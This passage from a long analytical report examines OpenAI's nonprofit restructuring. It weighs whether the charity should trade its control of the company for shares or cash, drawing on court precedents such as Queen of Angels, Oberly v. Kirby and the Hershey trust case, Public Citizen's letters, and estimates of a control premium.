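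Taylor also wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the profit cap, much of the nonprofit's potential wealth would come only after investors had received their maximum, which might not happen until after AGI, or ever. Ordinary shares have a value today, and their owner can sell them if no restrictions prevent it. A charity concerned with the arrival of AGI has good reason to want money beforehand. Altman's statement that money might not matter much after AGI, which the critics cite, also supports this argument, because if he was right, the nonprofit's claim on distant profits was worth less than it seemed.

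This is a good reason to exchange one economic right for another, but it does not explain why the nonprofit should also give up control. In October 2025 the nonprofit received its $130 billion stake and still kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI had made nearly the same promise about money under both plans. In May 2025 its lawyers told California's attorney general that the nonprofit could become the best-resourced charity in history while keeping control. Not for Private Gain's open letter had argued in April 2025 that the nonprofit was already free to pursue ambitious charitable work, and that there was no good reason why it should have to give up control to do it.

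To answer them, a defender has to show that the company would have failed or been worth much less if the nonprofit had stayed in charge. That argument is about raising capital and does not depend on what an endowment can do.

In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets "consist principally of its equity interests" in the for-profit business, and that nobody had diverted those interests to private use. They were replying to a petition from California nonprofit leaders, which had accused OpenAI of failing to protect charitable assets. When the nonprofit transferred assets to the business in 2019, it received a capped stake in return, as well as the right to profits above the cap. The board had obtained an independent valuation to show that the exchange was fair.

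If a charity's assets are mainly shares, it loses nothing by exchanging them for other shares of equal value. This argument works only if control is not a significant asset in its own right. Critics of the 2024 plan thought control was the most important thing the nonprofit had, so they saw an exchange that seemed fair to OpenAI's lawyers as a gift of control to the investors.

The letter is also a weak defense of the 2024 plan because OpenAI had dropped that plan ten days earlier. The lawyers insisted that the new proposal was "not a sale or a conversion", and they defended it partly by arguing that nonprofit control "ensures that funding for charitable activities will be prioritized". They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose charitable foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. They also quoted former employees who had supported Musk's lawsuit and called the 2019 structure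 a "fundamental safeguard". An attorney general who accepted these arguments would have had more reason to preserve nonprofit control than to let the directors sell it.

### Whether control is worth keeping

A stronger reason to prefer money is that control may do less good than its supporters think. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) examined companies that raise money from investors and then let people whom the investors cannot remove decide how much profit to sacrifice for a mission. They found only two companies where these people were fully protected from investors, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In both, they argued, the people in control hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they themselves wanted.

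Ben & Jerry's is the clearer case. When Unilever bought the business in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power over the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. After a long fight, Unilever let the company keep selling it there permanently in a 2022 deal. Fried and Reiter saw a similar pattern at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety, but he soon returned, most of the directors left, and several of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

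They also doubted that one or two companies with such guardians could do much for society, since companies without guardians would take any profitable opportunity they refused. If so, control of OpenAI is worth less to the mission than the critics believed, and the nonprofit should be willing to accept a lower price for it. A grant-making foundation has less of this weakness because it can support research or regulation that affects every developer.

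Fried and Reiter did not draw that conclusion. They were writing mainly about risks to investors, and they said they did not know whether society is better off with such guardians at OpenAI. Two companies are also a small sample, and a decision about ice cream sales in Israel is a poor guide to decisions about AGI. The OpenAI episode could also mean that the directors had legal authority but too little support among staff and investors to use it. A charity could respond to that weakness by strengthening its board instead of selling control. Even so, anyone who says that control is beyond price has to consider that the people who hold it may use it badly.

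### How far a court should trust this board

Critics had two answers to the argument from deference, the first of which was legal. The open letter's signers quoted *Oberly v. Kirby* for the rule that even a transaction approved by disinterested directors does not bind a charity if it poses "a clear threat to the charitable purpose". On their account, a judge should defer to the directors about which grants to make, but should examine independently whether giving up control would endanger the mission. The court would then make the comparison between control and money instead of the board, at least when the danger is clear.

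Their other answer was that the directors might not be disinterested. OpenAI's lawyers gave the attorney general a list of eight independent directors, including a former Treasury Secretary and a former head of the Gates Foundation, and pointed to a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. Lovely (2025), in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, quoted a former employee who dismissed the idea that these directors could act as an independent check on Altman and called the board "packed with a supermajority of Sam loyalists".

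The two sides meant different things by independence. OpenAI, like the IRS, considered a director independent if he or she had no financial interest in the business. The former employee was worried about loyalty to the chief executive, which can't be judged from a list of shareholdings. Leff recognized this problem when he discussed Musk's allegation that Altman had chosen the new directors. He wrote that the structure should still pass the IRS's control test because most of the directors would remain financially independent, but he also asked whether the test relied too much on who sits on the board and too little on who has the power.

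OpenAI had already accepted money on terms that depended on a restructuring, which raised a related doubt. The signers asked the attorneys general to find out whether the board had formally approved those terms and what it knew when it did. Courts defer to directors because directors are supposed to weigh the alternatives. If the board had already agreed to heavy costs for keeping the existing structure, it had made that alternative much harder to choose.

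### Public Citizen's case for taking the money

Public Citizen distrusted OpenAI at least as much as the open letter's signers did. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, first wrote to California's attorney general in January 2024, almost a year before OpenAI announced its plan. In that letter (*Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*), he argued that the business now appeared to control the charity, chiefly because of how Altman had returned to his job. He said a charity controlled by its own subsidiary was no longer serving its purpose, and California law allows the attorney general to seek a charity's dissolution on that ground. The assets would then have to go to another charity with the same or a similar purpose. Weissman suggested foundations for AI ethics and safety, and cited the conversion of the insurer Blue Cross of California as a model.

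The proposal avoids one of the objections to OpenAI's plan, since the money would still go toward the original subject. It also required a high price, which Weissman wanted to cover the nonprofit's ownership stake, its right to profits above the cap, and a larger control premium than usual. A buyer of control over OpenAI would get the usual power to run a company differently, plus the power to stop putting the mission ahead of profit. Weissman expected that second power to raise the company's value a great deal.

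It is consistent to call the nonprofit's control empty and still demand a large sum for it. A legal right can be useless in the hands of a board that will not exercise it and still be worth billions to investors who want to be rid of it, because they fear what a future board might do.

As OpenAI grew, Public Citizen raised the amount and became more insistent about who should receive it:

| Date | What Public Citizen wanted paid | Recipient |
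|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | The full value of the nonprofit's stake, its control and its claim to profits above the cap | Foundations for AI ethics and safety |
| September 2024 | At least $30 billion, plus a share in any AGI technology | An independent foundation |
| May 2025 | Fair market value, probably close to $100 billion | New independent charities |
| September 2025 | The full gain from removing the profit cap, possibly more than $100 billion | New independent charities |
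| October 2025 | The $130 billion stake plus the value of control | New charitable organizations |

Unlike critics who thought only that the nonprofit would be underpaid, Public Citizen objected to the existing nonprofit receiving the payment. *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, its letter of 17 December 2024 to both attorneys general, argued that the existing board could not bargain honestly with the business. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and would run the company after the separation. Taylor had confirmed that the board had discussed giving Altman shares, although Altman reportedly denied that he would receive a 7% stake. The nonprofit also seemed to have given up its bargaining power, because it must have agreed to end its control, as the new investors demanded, before anyone had settled what it would receive in return.

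Public Citizen thought payment in shares would make matters worse, because the same compromised board would manage the shares. At OpenAI's valuation of about $150 billion, a $30 billion payment would be 20% of the company and would probably make the nonprofit its largest shareholder. Weissman made the same objection in Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025), saying OpenAI was proposing to compensate the charitable sector "basically by paying themselves".

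On the day OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control, Public Citizen called the decision a commitment to the status quo and said that the business should become an independent company after paying fair market value to charity.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent the next day, urged the attorneys general to reject the arrangement. The nonprofit would have both formal control and a very large block of shares, and Public Citizen expected it to use both to support management. Since outside shareholders could not remove the managers, OpenAI's leaders would then answer to fewer people than the leaders of an ordinary public company do.

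Public Citizen also questioned the amount. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in less than two years, partly because investors expected the profit cap to disappear. Public Citizen argued that OpenAI should pay at least the difference between $500 billion and what the company would have been worth with the cap. If that second figure were $350 billion, for example, the minimum would be $150 billion. But nobody can observe the second figure, and Public Citizen acknowledged that new technology and a growing market share had also raised the valuation. Its formula would also give the charity the whole gain from removing the cap, which would leave investors little reason to want the change.

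The open letter's signers agreed with much of Public Citizen's diagnosis, but they asked the attorneys general to repair the board and either supervise the repairs or appoint an independent body to do so. Their approach has the advantage of being reversible. If the attorneys general strengthen the board and it still fails, they can consider a sale later. After a sale, no charity has a duty to direct how OpenAI develops AGI, and a later attorney general has no directors with that duty to hold to account.

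Public Citizen's own account gives some support to the idea that the nonprofit could be repaired. In the December 2024 letter, it described the board that dismissed Altman as what a true nonprofit board at OpenAI would look like. If that board was doing its job, the fault lay with the people who replaced it and the pressure that forced it out. Better directors with more protection might then succeed. Public Citizen could reply that the same investors and employees would put the same pressure on any new board.

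Its September 2025 letter proposed that the attorneys general dissolve the nonprofit and transfer its controlling interest and shares to new charities that would advance the original mission. This version of the remedy avoids the disagreement about price because control would pass from one charity to another without being sold. Even someone who thinks control has no price could accept it. Weissman was less clear after OpenAI completed the recapitalization. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, he asked for new organizations to receive "the value of its independent controlling interest", which could mean the power itself or a payment for giving it up.

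## What earlier court rulings say about charities that sell what they run

No court had ruled on a charity's sale of control over an AI company, so both sides had to argue from older cases. Not for Private Gain cites four in its notes: two California cases about a medical college and a hospital, a Delaware case about a family foundation's shares, and a Pennsylvania case about the chocolate maker Hershey. Defenders of a sale can point to the 1990s, when regulators let many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers become for-profit companies in return for payments to new foundations. These examples bear on whether a charity must keep what it runs or may sell it and use the money for the same purpose.

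### A college that changed the medicine it taught

The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, a California charity, trained osteopaths from 1914. Osteopaths held the same license as other doctors, but their training emphasized the muscles and skeleton and treatment by hand. In 1961 most of the trustees resolved to drop "osteopathic" from the college's name and seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. California's attorney general had already reviewed the plan and decided not to object because he did not think it would harm the public interest.

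In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), Justice Traynor wrote for California's Supreme Court that the attorney general had applied the wrong test, because a charity does not meet its duty to its own purposes by doing something else that is good for the public. The trustees had also relied on a phrase in the college's articles of incorporation that allowed it to teach every branch of learning connected with health. Traynor replied that, if the plaintiffs' account was true, the college could teach conventional medicine only to the extent that doing so helped train osteopaths.

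Critics of OpenAI's 2024 plan can use both points. Under the first, an attorney general could not approve the plan merely because hospitals and schools would gain from it. Under the second, the phrase in OpenAI's purpose clause about funding AI research would describe one way of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not a separate purpose that the nonprofit could pursue instead.

But the Supreme Court decided only that the three trustees could sue and that the facts they alleged would amount to a breach. It did not find that any trustee had done wrong, because the trial judge had dismissed the suit before hearing evidence. Whether the new curriculum differed from the old one was a question for trial. Traynor noted that nobody had raised cy pres, and the one dissenting judge wrote only about who had the right to sue. The college kept its assets and went on teaching medicine. Because it sold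 nothing, the judges had no reason to consider whether money could replace what a charity runs.

Applied literally, the *Holt* rule also helps the critics less than it seems to. Traynor wanted to protect donors, and OpenAI's donors gave their money under the original certificate, which mentioned funding AI research but not AGI. A foundation that made grants for such research would arguably be doing what those donors gave money for. Critics could answer that Traynor also considered what the college had told the public when it asked for money, and that OpenAI promised in its founding announcement that its work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Neither the certificate nor the announcement mentions grants for health care.

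### A hospital leased out to pay for clinics

*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), by Presiding Justice Kaus, is much closer to the OpenAI dispute because it involved a charity that wanted to stop running its hospital, collect money for it and spend the money on other charitable work.

The charity Queen of Angels had run a Catholic hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. By 1971 the hospital was in financial difficulty, and the charity's board leased it to W.D.C. Services, a company of hospital entrepreneurs, for 25 years with options to extend for another 20. The company guaranteed at least $800,000 a year in rent for the first two years and $1 million a year after that. The charity kept its outpatient clinic and planned to spend much of the rent on new clinics in east and south central Los Angeles that would treat poor people for free.

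California's attorney general objected that the charity was abandoning its main purpose. The trial judge upheld the lease, but three appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision. Kaus was willing to assume that free clinics were a desirable use of the money, but he thought this was irrelevant because the charity's articles committed it to running a hospital. The charity could keep its assets only if it continued to do so. Otherwise, they would go to the successors named in its articles.

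Kaus ruled against the lease solely because of the charity's purpose, without asking whether the rent was fair. Even an honest board could not have agreed to the lease at any rent, and none of the other cases comes as close to a ruling that no price is enough. Kaus also did not rely on misconduct, although the lawyer who negotiated the lease sat on the charity's board and stood to earn a percentage of the rent. He called this mixture of roles "legal and professional dynamite", but concluded that the lawyer seemed to have followed the disclosure rules, and he rejected the attorney general's attack on the fee.

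In *Queen of Angels*, Los Angeles would presumably have kept the hospital under its new operator, but this did not save the lease either, because the charity had to run the hospital itself. OpenAI's defenders face a similar difficulty when they point out that the PBC would have kept building AGI under the same mission statement.

The parallel with the 2024 plan is close in most respects:

| | Queen of Angels, 1971 | OpenAI's nonprofit, 2024 plan |
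|---|---|---|
| What it would stop doing | Running a hospital | Governing an AI developer |
| Who would take over | A hospital company | A PBC with OpenAI's mission as its stated benefit |
| What it would receive | Rent, rising to at least $1 million a year | Shares in the PBC |
| What it would do instead | Run free clinics for the poor | Make grants for health care, education and science |
| Main purpose in its founding document | To operate a hospital in Los Angeles | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
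| Its record | 44 years running one hospital | About three years running a laboratory, then almost six governing a company |

A defender of OpenAI would point to the difference in the two charities' stated purposes. Queen of Angels' articles named an activity, operating a hospital, whereas OpenAI's purpose clause names a result and does not say that the nonprofit must control anything. The test Kaus took from *Holt* was whether the articles authorized the new purpose, and he noted that Queen of Angels' articles did not even mention clinics. OpenAI's clause mentions funding AI research. Queen of Angels would have had a far stronger case if its articles had allowed it to operate "and/or fund" hospitals and it had wanted to spend the rent on hospitals run by others.

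This defense would not work for the grants OpenAI announced. The clinics would at least have treated the sick, so they were closer to the hospital's purpose than the grants were to the nonprofit's.

Critics can reply that Kaus considered the charity's conduct as well as the wording of its articles. The articles listed several purposes, including acts of Christian charity among the sick and the education of nurses, and the charity argued that these were broad enough to cover clinics. Kaus agreed that it could pay for clinics as well as a hospital, but said that the hospital connected the other purposes. He based this on the charity's name, the order and wording of the listed purposes, and a revenue clause written on the assumption that the hospital would continue. He found confirmation in the charity's conduct, since it had run a hospital without interruption, asked the public for donations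 to the hospital and told the tax authorities that it was in the "business of running a hospital".

OpenAI has left plenty of similar evidence in the nonprofit's record of directing an AI developer and in its leaders' statements about why control mattered. A judge who followed Kaus could conclude that governing an AI developer holds the nonprofit's other work together, as the hospital did for Queen of Angels. However, Kaus thought the articles were clear before he turned to the charity's conduct. A judge would have to rely much more on outside evidence to read control into OpenAI's clause, and Delaware judges consult such evidence less readily than California judges do. Queen of Angels was also a California corporation, so a Delaware court would not have to follow the decision.

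As Kaus described it, a charity that gives up its main purpose loses its assets to a successor. That is close to what Public Citizen wanted for OpenAI's nonprofit, but the open letter's signers wanted the nonprofit to keep both its control and its assets.

Courts may defer to directors about how to run a charity, but the judges in *Queen of Angels* still looked at what the charity got in return for its money. The order of nuns who had founded the hospital claimed $16 million for its past work there, and the board unanimously agreed to settle the claim with pensions. Every sister over 70 would get $200 a month, even if she had never worked at the hospital. The trial judge found that the order had always treated the extra work as a gift, and that the board had no reasonable basis for thinking it owed anything. The appeal judges agreed and left the pension agreement void.

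### A foundation that exchanged its largest shareholding

Critics of the 2024 plan often invoke a "special duty" that comes from *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case that Delaware's attorney general lost. The Supreme Court of Delaware approved a charity's exchange of its main asset for other shares, even though every director who voted for it had a conflict of interest.

The charity was the F.M. Kirby Foundation, which a retail magnate had set up in 1931. By 1985 about 80% of its wealth was in shares of Alleghany, a holding company of which it owned 15%. A federal tax rule, meant to discourage foundations from controlling businesses, required it to cut this stake to 2% by 1986 or pay an extra tax. Alleghany offered to take back the shares in exchange for American Express stock it owned. Fred Kirby, the foundation's president, was also Alleghany's chairman, and he and the foundation's three other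 directors all held large blocks of Alleghany stock.

The two sides negotiated for more than a month. Alleghany's bankers wanted a discount because the foundation had to sell, and the foundation's lawyer wanted a premium because Alleghany would save a lot of tax. They settled on market prices, and the foundation swapped about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares. The attorney general argued that the swap was unfair to the foundation, which had not looked for other buyers or hired a bank to assess the price.

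Because no director was independent, the court required proof that both the bargaining and the price were entirely fair, and it found that they were. Any other buyer would have demanded a discount, so selling at the market price was better for the foundation than its next best option.

The Delaware ruling that best supports the sellers held that a charity may exchange its dominant shareholding for other shares of equal value, even when there are conflicts of interest, if the terms are fair. Delaware law defines the duties of OpenAI's directors. The judges also refused to apply the strict rules for trustees, as the attorney general had urged. They wrote that a founder who sets up a corporation has chosen the "far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law", and that courts should respect that choice.

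The Kirby Foundation, though, gave up an investment. Its certificate allowed it to support religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational work, and American Express shares could pay for that as well as Alleghany shares could. The court reasoned similarly when it considered whether the foundation's members should have voted on the exchange, which depended on whether the deal substantially affected the foundation's existence and purpose. The court found that it did not, because the foundation was in the "business" of holding securities and giving away the profits, and still would be afterward. OpenAI's nonprofit governed an AI developer, and the 2024 plan would have ended that role. The court also saw no reason to think that the foundation's block of shares deserved a control premium, so it never had to consider a sale of control. And tax law required the foundation to sell, while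 OpenAI wanted to end nonprofit control because investors wanted it.

Both sides can use the court's reasoning about price. Alleghany saved about $26 million in tax through the exchange, and the attorney general wanted the foundation to receive a share of the savings. The judges refused, reasoning that a fair price depends on what an asset is worth to the charity, not to the buyer. OpenAI could cite this against Public Citizen's demand that charity receive the full gain from removing the profit cap. But the Kirby Foundation's alternative was to sell to someone else on worse terms, while OpenAI's nonprofit could keep what it had. By Wiblin's reasoning about reservation prices, control could be worth more to the nonprofit than any bid, although the court considered only financial value.

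The court wrote that the special duty arose because the Kirby Foundation had a "limited charitable purpose", and Not for Private Gain applied those words to OpenAI. But the foundation could support almost any kind of charity. The judges called its purpose limited by comparison with an ordinary business, which may do anything lawful. The duty therefore applies to every Delaware charity, whether its purpose is broad or narrow, and does not by itself require a charity to keep a particular asset.

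The critics also quote a footnote in *Oberly*, where the judges wrote that even independent directors cannot approve a deal that clearly threatens the charity's purpose. The judges added that they would examine such an approval more closely for a charity than for a business. They did not need this point to decide the case, because the Kirby Foundation had no independent directors. A later court would probably take the footnote seriously, since Delaware's highest court wrote it, but the judges did not say how clear the threat has to be.

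### The halted sale of Hershey

The Hershey case is the only one of the four in which a charity tried to sell control of a large company. In 1909 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife created a trust to support a school for orphans in Derry Township, Pennsylvania. In 1918 Hershey gave it most of his fortune, including the controlling shares in his company. By 2002 the trust held 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and its trustees decided to sell all of its shares to diversify the trust's investments. According to Fortune (2016), the chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company.

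Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to intervene. On 4 September 2002 Judge Warren Morgan temporarily barred the trustees from committing themselves to a sale. Two weeks later a state appeals court upheld that order in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), with President Judge Colins writing the opinion.

Not for Private Gain calls the case instructive and says the court found even a control premium inadequate. That gives too much weight to a temporary order. Morgan asked whether an immediate premium was "a reasonable trade-off" for keeping control permanently, and listed this among the issues that needed fuller investigation. Colins decided even less, because he asked only whether there were any apparently reasonable grounds for the order. He left open the trustees' main argument, that an attorney general may not block a lawful sale to protect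 the public.

Morgan was persuaded mainly by the risk of harm to the town. A former chief executive of Hershey Foods had testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and consider closing plants. Morgan concluded that the attorney general had shown a sufficient risk to the company's workers and to Derry Township, but he did not find that the orphans would be worse off. PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale* quotes the attorney general as wanting "a hard look" at how a sale would affect the Hershey community.

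Some of Morgan's opinion concerns the charity's purpose. He described Hershey as a man who cared about children and his community, and he thought Hershey's arrangements might show that he intended the trust to keep the company. Morgan also noted that the trustees did not need the money. In 1999 they had told the same court that the trust's accumulated income was more than enough to run the school, and Morgan saw no reason they could not raise any cash they did need by selling fewer shares and keeping control. But the school trust existed for the children, and Hershey had set up separate charities for the township's residents and its public schools, which makes it harder to treat the town as a beneficiary of the school trust.

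The law professors Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, argued that the intervention to block the Hershey sale hurt the children it should have protected. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale, and fell to $65 after the trustees gave it up. After adjusting for other influences on the price, they estimated that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion in total, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Blocking the sale also left the trust dependent on one company. Fourteen years later, Sitkoff was still warning in Fortune that money meant to rescue needy children was "being exposed to needless risk".

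An estimate based on one company's share price is uncertain, and it measures the trust's wealth, not the children's education. The trust already had more income than the school could use, so another $850 million would have done little for the trust's purpose unless the trustees found a way to help more children. They could have tried to do that without selling. Wiblin made a similar point about foundations that try to influence AI.

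No judge ever decided whether the trustees could sell. The trustees abandoned the plan in September 2002. According to a 2004 law review note by Komoroski, they settled with the attorney general out of court and voted against selling. In October, Judge Morgan dismissed his order as moot. *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*, in Convenience Store News, reported that he also described the board as "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve" and ordered it to notify the attorney general if it ever planned to sell control again.

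As a precedent for the OpenAI dispute, the case is both stronger and weaker than the signers suggested. Owning a chocolate company helped orphans only by earning money, so control was much less closely tied to the charity's purpose than it is at OpenAI, and the judges still temporarily stopped the sale. One reason was that nobody could undo it later, which would also be true of a sale of control over OpenAI. But the judges acted mainly to protect people outside the charity. Traynor had refused to let California's attorney general excuse a change of purpose on the ground that it did not harm the public. It would be odd, then, to let an attorney general block a sale for harming the public if the sale served the charity's purpose. This problem is smaller for OpenAI because its nonprofit exists to benefit all humanity, so a sale that harmed the public through AGI would harm the charity's own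 beneficiaries.

### Hospitals and insurers that became foundations

In the 1990s many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers sold their businesses or became for-profit companies. State regulators often accepted this on condition that the charity's value went to a foundation. These conversions are the sellers' best evidence that money can replace something a charity runs.

Blue Cross of California, which Weissman held up as a model, had a structure like OpenAI's. In 1993 this nonprofit insurer moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public while keeping control. Regulators at first did not require it to give its wealth to charity, but they changed their position after consumer groups and state legislators objected. In 1996 the nonprofit gave up WellPoint, and two new foundations, the California Endowment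 and the California HealthCare Foundation, received more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint stock.

Nobody seriously claimed that the insurer had to keep control of WellPoint permanently. One reason is that its purpose was easier to serve with money. A nonprofit health insurer exists to help people get and pay for medical care, which a foundation can do through grants. By then Blue Cross plans also behaved much like commercial insurers, which is why Congress had ended their full exemption from federal income tax in 1986. Their control of an insurance business did little for the public that a commercial owner would not do.

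But breadth of purpose cannot explain all the conversions, because hospitals converted too, and Queen of Angels was a hospital charity whose purpose did not include even clinics. It also matters whether the money from a sale can buy much of what the charity provided before. A charity that sells its hospital can pay other hospitals and doctors to treat the same patients, but OpenAI's nonprofit could not easily pay another AI company to let it decide when to release a model.

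California's legislators wanted more than a fair price even when a charity sells a hospital. Under a law they passed in 1996, a nonprofit hospital needs the attorney general's consent before it sells to a for-profit buyer. The attorney general may consider whether the buyer is paying fair market value, whether the charity will use the proceeds consistently with the trust under which it held the hospital, and how the sale will affect local people's access to care. The law does not cover AI companies, but it is the state's best-known model for turning a charity's business into money, and it includes a test of purpose.

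The conversions also carry less legal weight than the court cases. Regulators and companies negotiated most of them, so they show what officials were willing to accept, not what a judge would have decided if an attorney general had insisted that a charity keep its business.

### Which version of the argument the cases support

The law requires a charity to pursue its purpose, but it requires the charity to keep what it runs only if running it is that purpose. The strict version of the critics' argument therefore works only if a judge treats control of OpenAI as Kaus treated the hospital. A California judge could do so, because the nonprofit's history and its leaders' promises would count as evidence there. This is less likely in Delaware, where the wording of the purpose clause would count for more.

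If control is only a means, *Oberly* is the most relevant authority, and it leads to the comparative version of the argument. A court would ask whether giving up control threatened the nonprofit's purpose, which is a harder test for the critics than a simple comparison of control with money. The Delaware judges wrote of a "clear" threat and a "palpable and identifiable" one, and they would not second-guess the wisdom of decisions that were valid on their face. A sale that was somewhat worse for the mission than keeping control might be a mistake by the directors and still be lawful, so the critics would need to show that the gap was large and obvious.

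A simpler defect in the 2024 plan, as OpenAI announced it, was that the nonprofit would make grants for work outside its purpose. Under *Holt* and *Queen of Angels*, a higher price would not have fixed this, because it would only have funded more of that work. On this narrow point, the critics were right that no payment could be enough. If OpenAI had limited the grants to AI, the critics would have had to prove that even very large grants could not buy comparable influence over how companies build AGI.

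## Whether money can buy the influence that control gives

A company's control and its profits can belong to different owners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that at the outdoor clothing maker Patagonia, a trust holds 2% of the shares and all of the votes, while a separate nonprofit holds the other 98% and the right to the profits. A buyer could price the control and the profits separately.

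Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had full control of the business but a much less certain claim on its money. That claim consisted of a direct stake, which Reuters put at about 2% in November 2023, and the profits above the investors' caps. The critics' comparative argument is about control, but almost every dollar figure in the dispute is a price for the financial claim.

### What each published figure covers

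The first figures for what the nonprofit would receive came from press reports. In October 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI planned to give it at least 25% of the new company, and in late January 2025 the Financial Times reported a lower, still provisional sum of around $30 billion. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI for $100 Billion?* compared both with Musk's February 2025 bid. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculated that $30 billion would be 19% of OpenAI at the $157 billion valuation investors gave it in October, or 9% at the $340 billion they were discussing by January.

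| Date | Amount | What it covers | Does it price control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $37.5 billion | At least 25% of the planned PBC | Not separately |
| January 2025 | About $30 billion | Roughly 9–19% of the planned PBC | Not separately |
| February 2025 | $97.4 billion | Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets | Probably, in one sum with the profit claims |
| October 2025 | About $130 billion | 26% of the PBC's ordinary shares | No, since the nonprofit kept its control rights |
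| October 2025 | Not disclosed | A warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold | No |
| December 2026 | $167 billion | The shares ($140.2 billion) and rights to further shares ($26.8 billion) at the end of 2025 | No |

Only Musk's bid, which Altman rejected the same day, comes close to a market price for control, though what it would have bought is unclear. Lovely assumed in Obsolete that it covered everything the nonprofit owned, including its power over the business and its claim on profits above the caps, but Musk's group did not say how much it was offering for each. Scott Alexander, however, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Musk had guaranteed the nonprofit would keep a controlling share, in which case the bid was mostly for profits.

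The bid created a problem for the board, because Musk's group also promised to match any higher offer. Alexander asked what honest director would refuse $97 billion and then accept about $40 billion from Altman. He suggested the directors could answer that keeping Musk away from the technology was worth losing $57 billion. That answer would be reasonable, but it would concede to the critics that who controls OpenAI matters to the mission by tens of billions of dollars. The board would then have to explain why the PBC's shareholders were an acceptable choice.

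The later figures are much higher than the earlier ones in dollars, mostly because OpenAI grew. Its valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to about $500 billion a year later, and 26% of the earlier valuation would have been $41 billion. The nonprofit received about the same percentage for keeping much of its control (26%) as The Information had reported it would receive for giving up all of it (at least 25%). Either the reported offer included almost nothing for control, or the attorneys general later got the nonprofit a much better price for its economic rights. The drop to $30 billion in between suggests that the percentage was open to bargaining throughout.

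A warrant is a right to obtain shares later if a stated condition is met. OpenAI said the nonprofit would get shares if the share price had risen more than tenfold "after 15 years", but didn't say how many. Not for Private Gain read the condition as a rise at any point within the 15 years. A tenfold rise over exactly 15 years is about 16.6% a year, and from a starting value of $500 billion it would mean a company worth about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the $167 billion total from the tax filing as shares and warrants, so the $26.8 billion that EconoTimes lists as share rights appears to be the value of this warrant. Outsiders can't check that value without knowing the number of shares.

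### Putting a price on control alone

When one company buys another, it usually pays a control premium of 20% to 30% over the price of the shares, and sometimes as much as 70%. Lovely applied this range to the $300 billion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly discussing in February 2025 and concluded that the nonprofit's control could be worth from $60 billion to $210 billion.

The method probably counts part of the value twice. Investors in the October 2024 round had made their money conditional on the end of nonprofit control, so the price they agreed to already included some of the value of ending it. Alexander wrote that OpenAI must therefore have been worth less than the round's $157 billion valuation while the nonprofit was still in charge, though maybe not much less.

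He also used made-up numbers to explain how a payment in shares could leave everyone richer. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit's control and would be worth $100 billion without it. A new company with no assets of its own offers the nonprofit 40% of its shares in exchange for OpenAI. After the deal, the nonprofit has shares worth $40 billion instead of an asset worth $30 billion, and the other shareholders have $60 billion. Any offer between 30% and 100% would leave the nonprofit financially better off and give the other shareholders something. The $70 billion gain comes entirely from ending the nonprofit's control, and the control premium is the part of that gain the nonprofit keeps. A valuation expert can estimate the gain, but the split depends on bargaining, and this board was not in a strong position to bargain.

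Lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit was owed a premium for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer that the law did not require a separate payment for control on top of the nonprofit's share of the company's value. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be paid for everything of value it lost, including control. In her late 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Chan Loui said she understood that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed with her in principle, and that the figure she had heard was 40%.

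Wiblin suggested imagining an auction in which Google, Microsoft and the world's governments all bid for control of OpenAI, and asking what the winner would pay. Chan Loui pointed out that under OpenAI's plan there might be no winner, since the shares could be spread so widely that no one held a majority. The nonprofit would then lose control without any single buyer acquiring it. Investors would still gain, but the gain would be spread among them, and an ordinary control premium is a poor guide to its size.

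Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, doubted that anyone could price control. He told Lovely that if AGI was five years away, control might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money", since by then people might all be on the beach or all be dead. If AGI makes its owners extremely rich, control has a huge financial value that bidders could at least try to estimate. If AGI could kill everyone, control is valuable because it might prevent that. Preventing a catastrophe matters most to the nonprofit's purpose, but it earns no return, so no bidder would pay for it.

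### What giving up the profit cap cost

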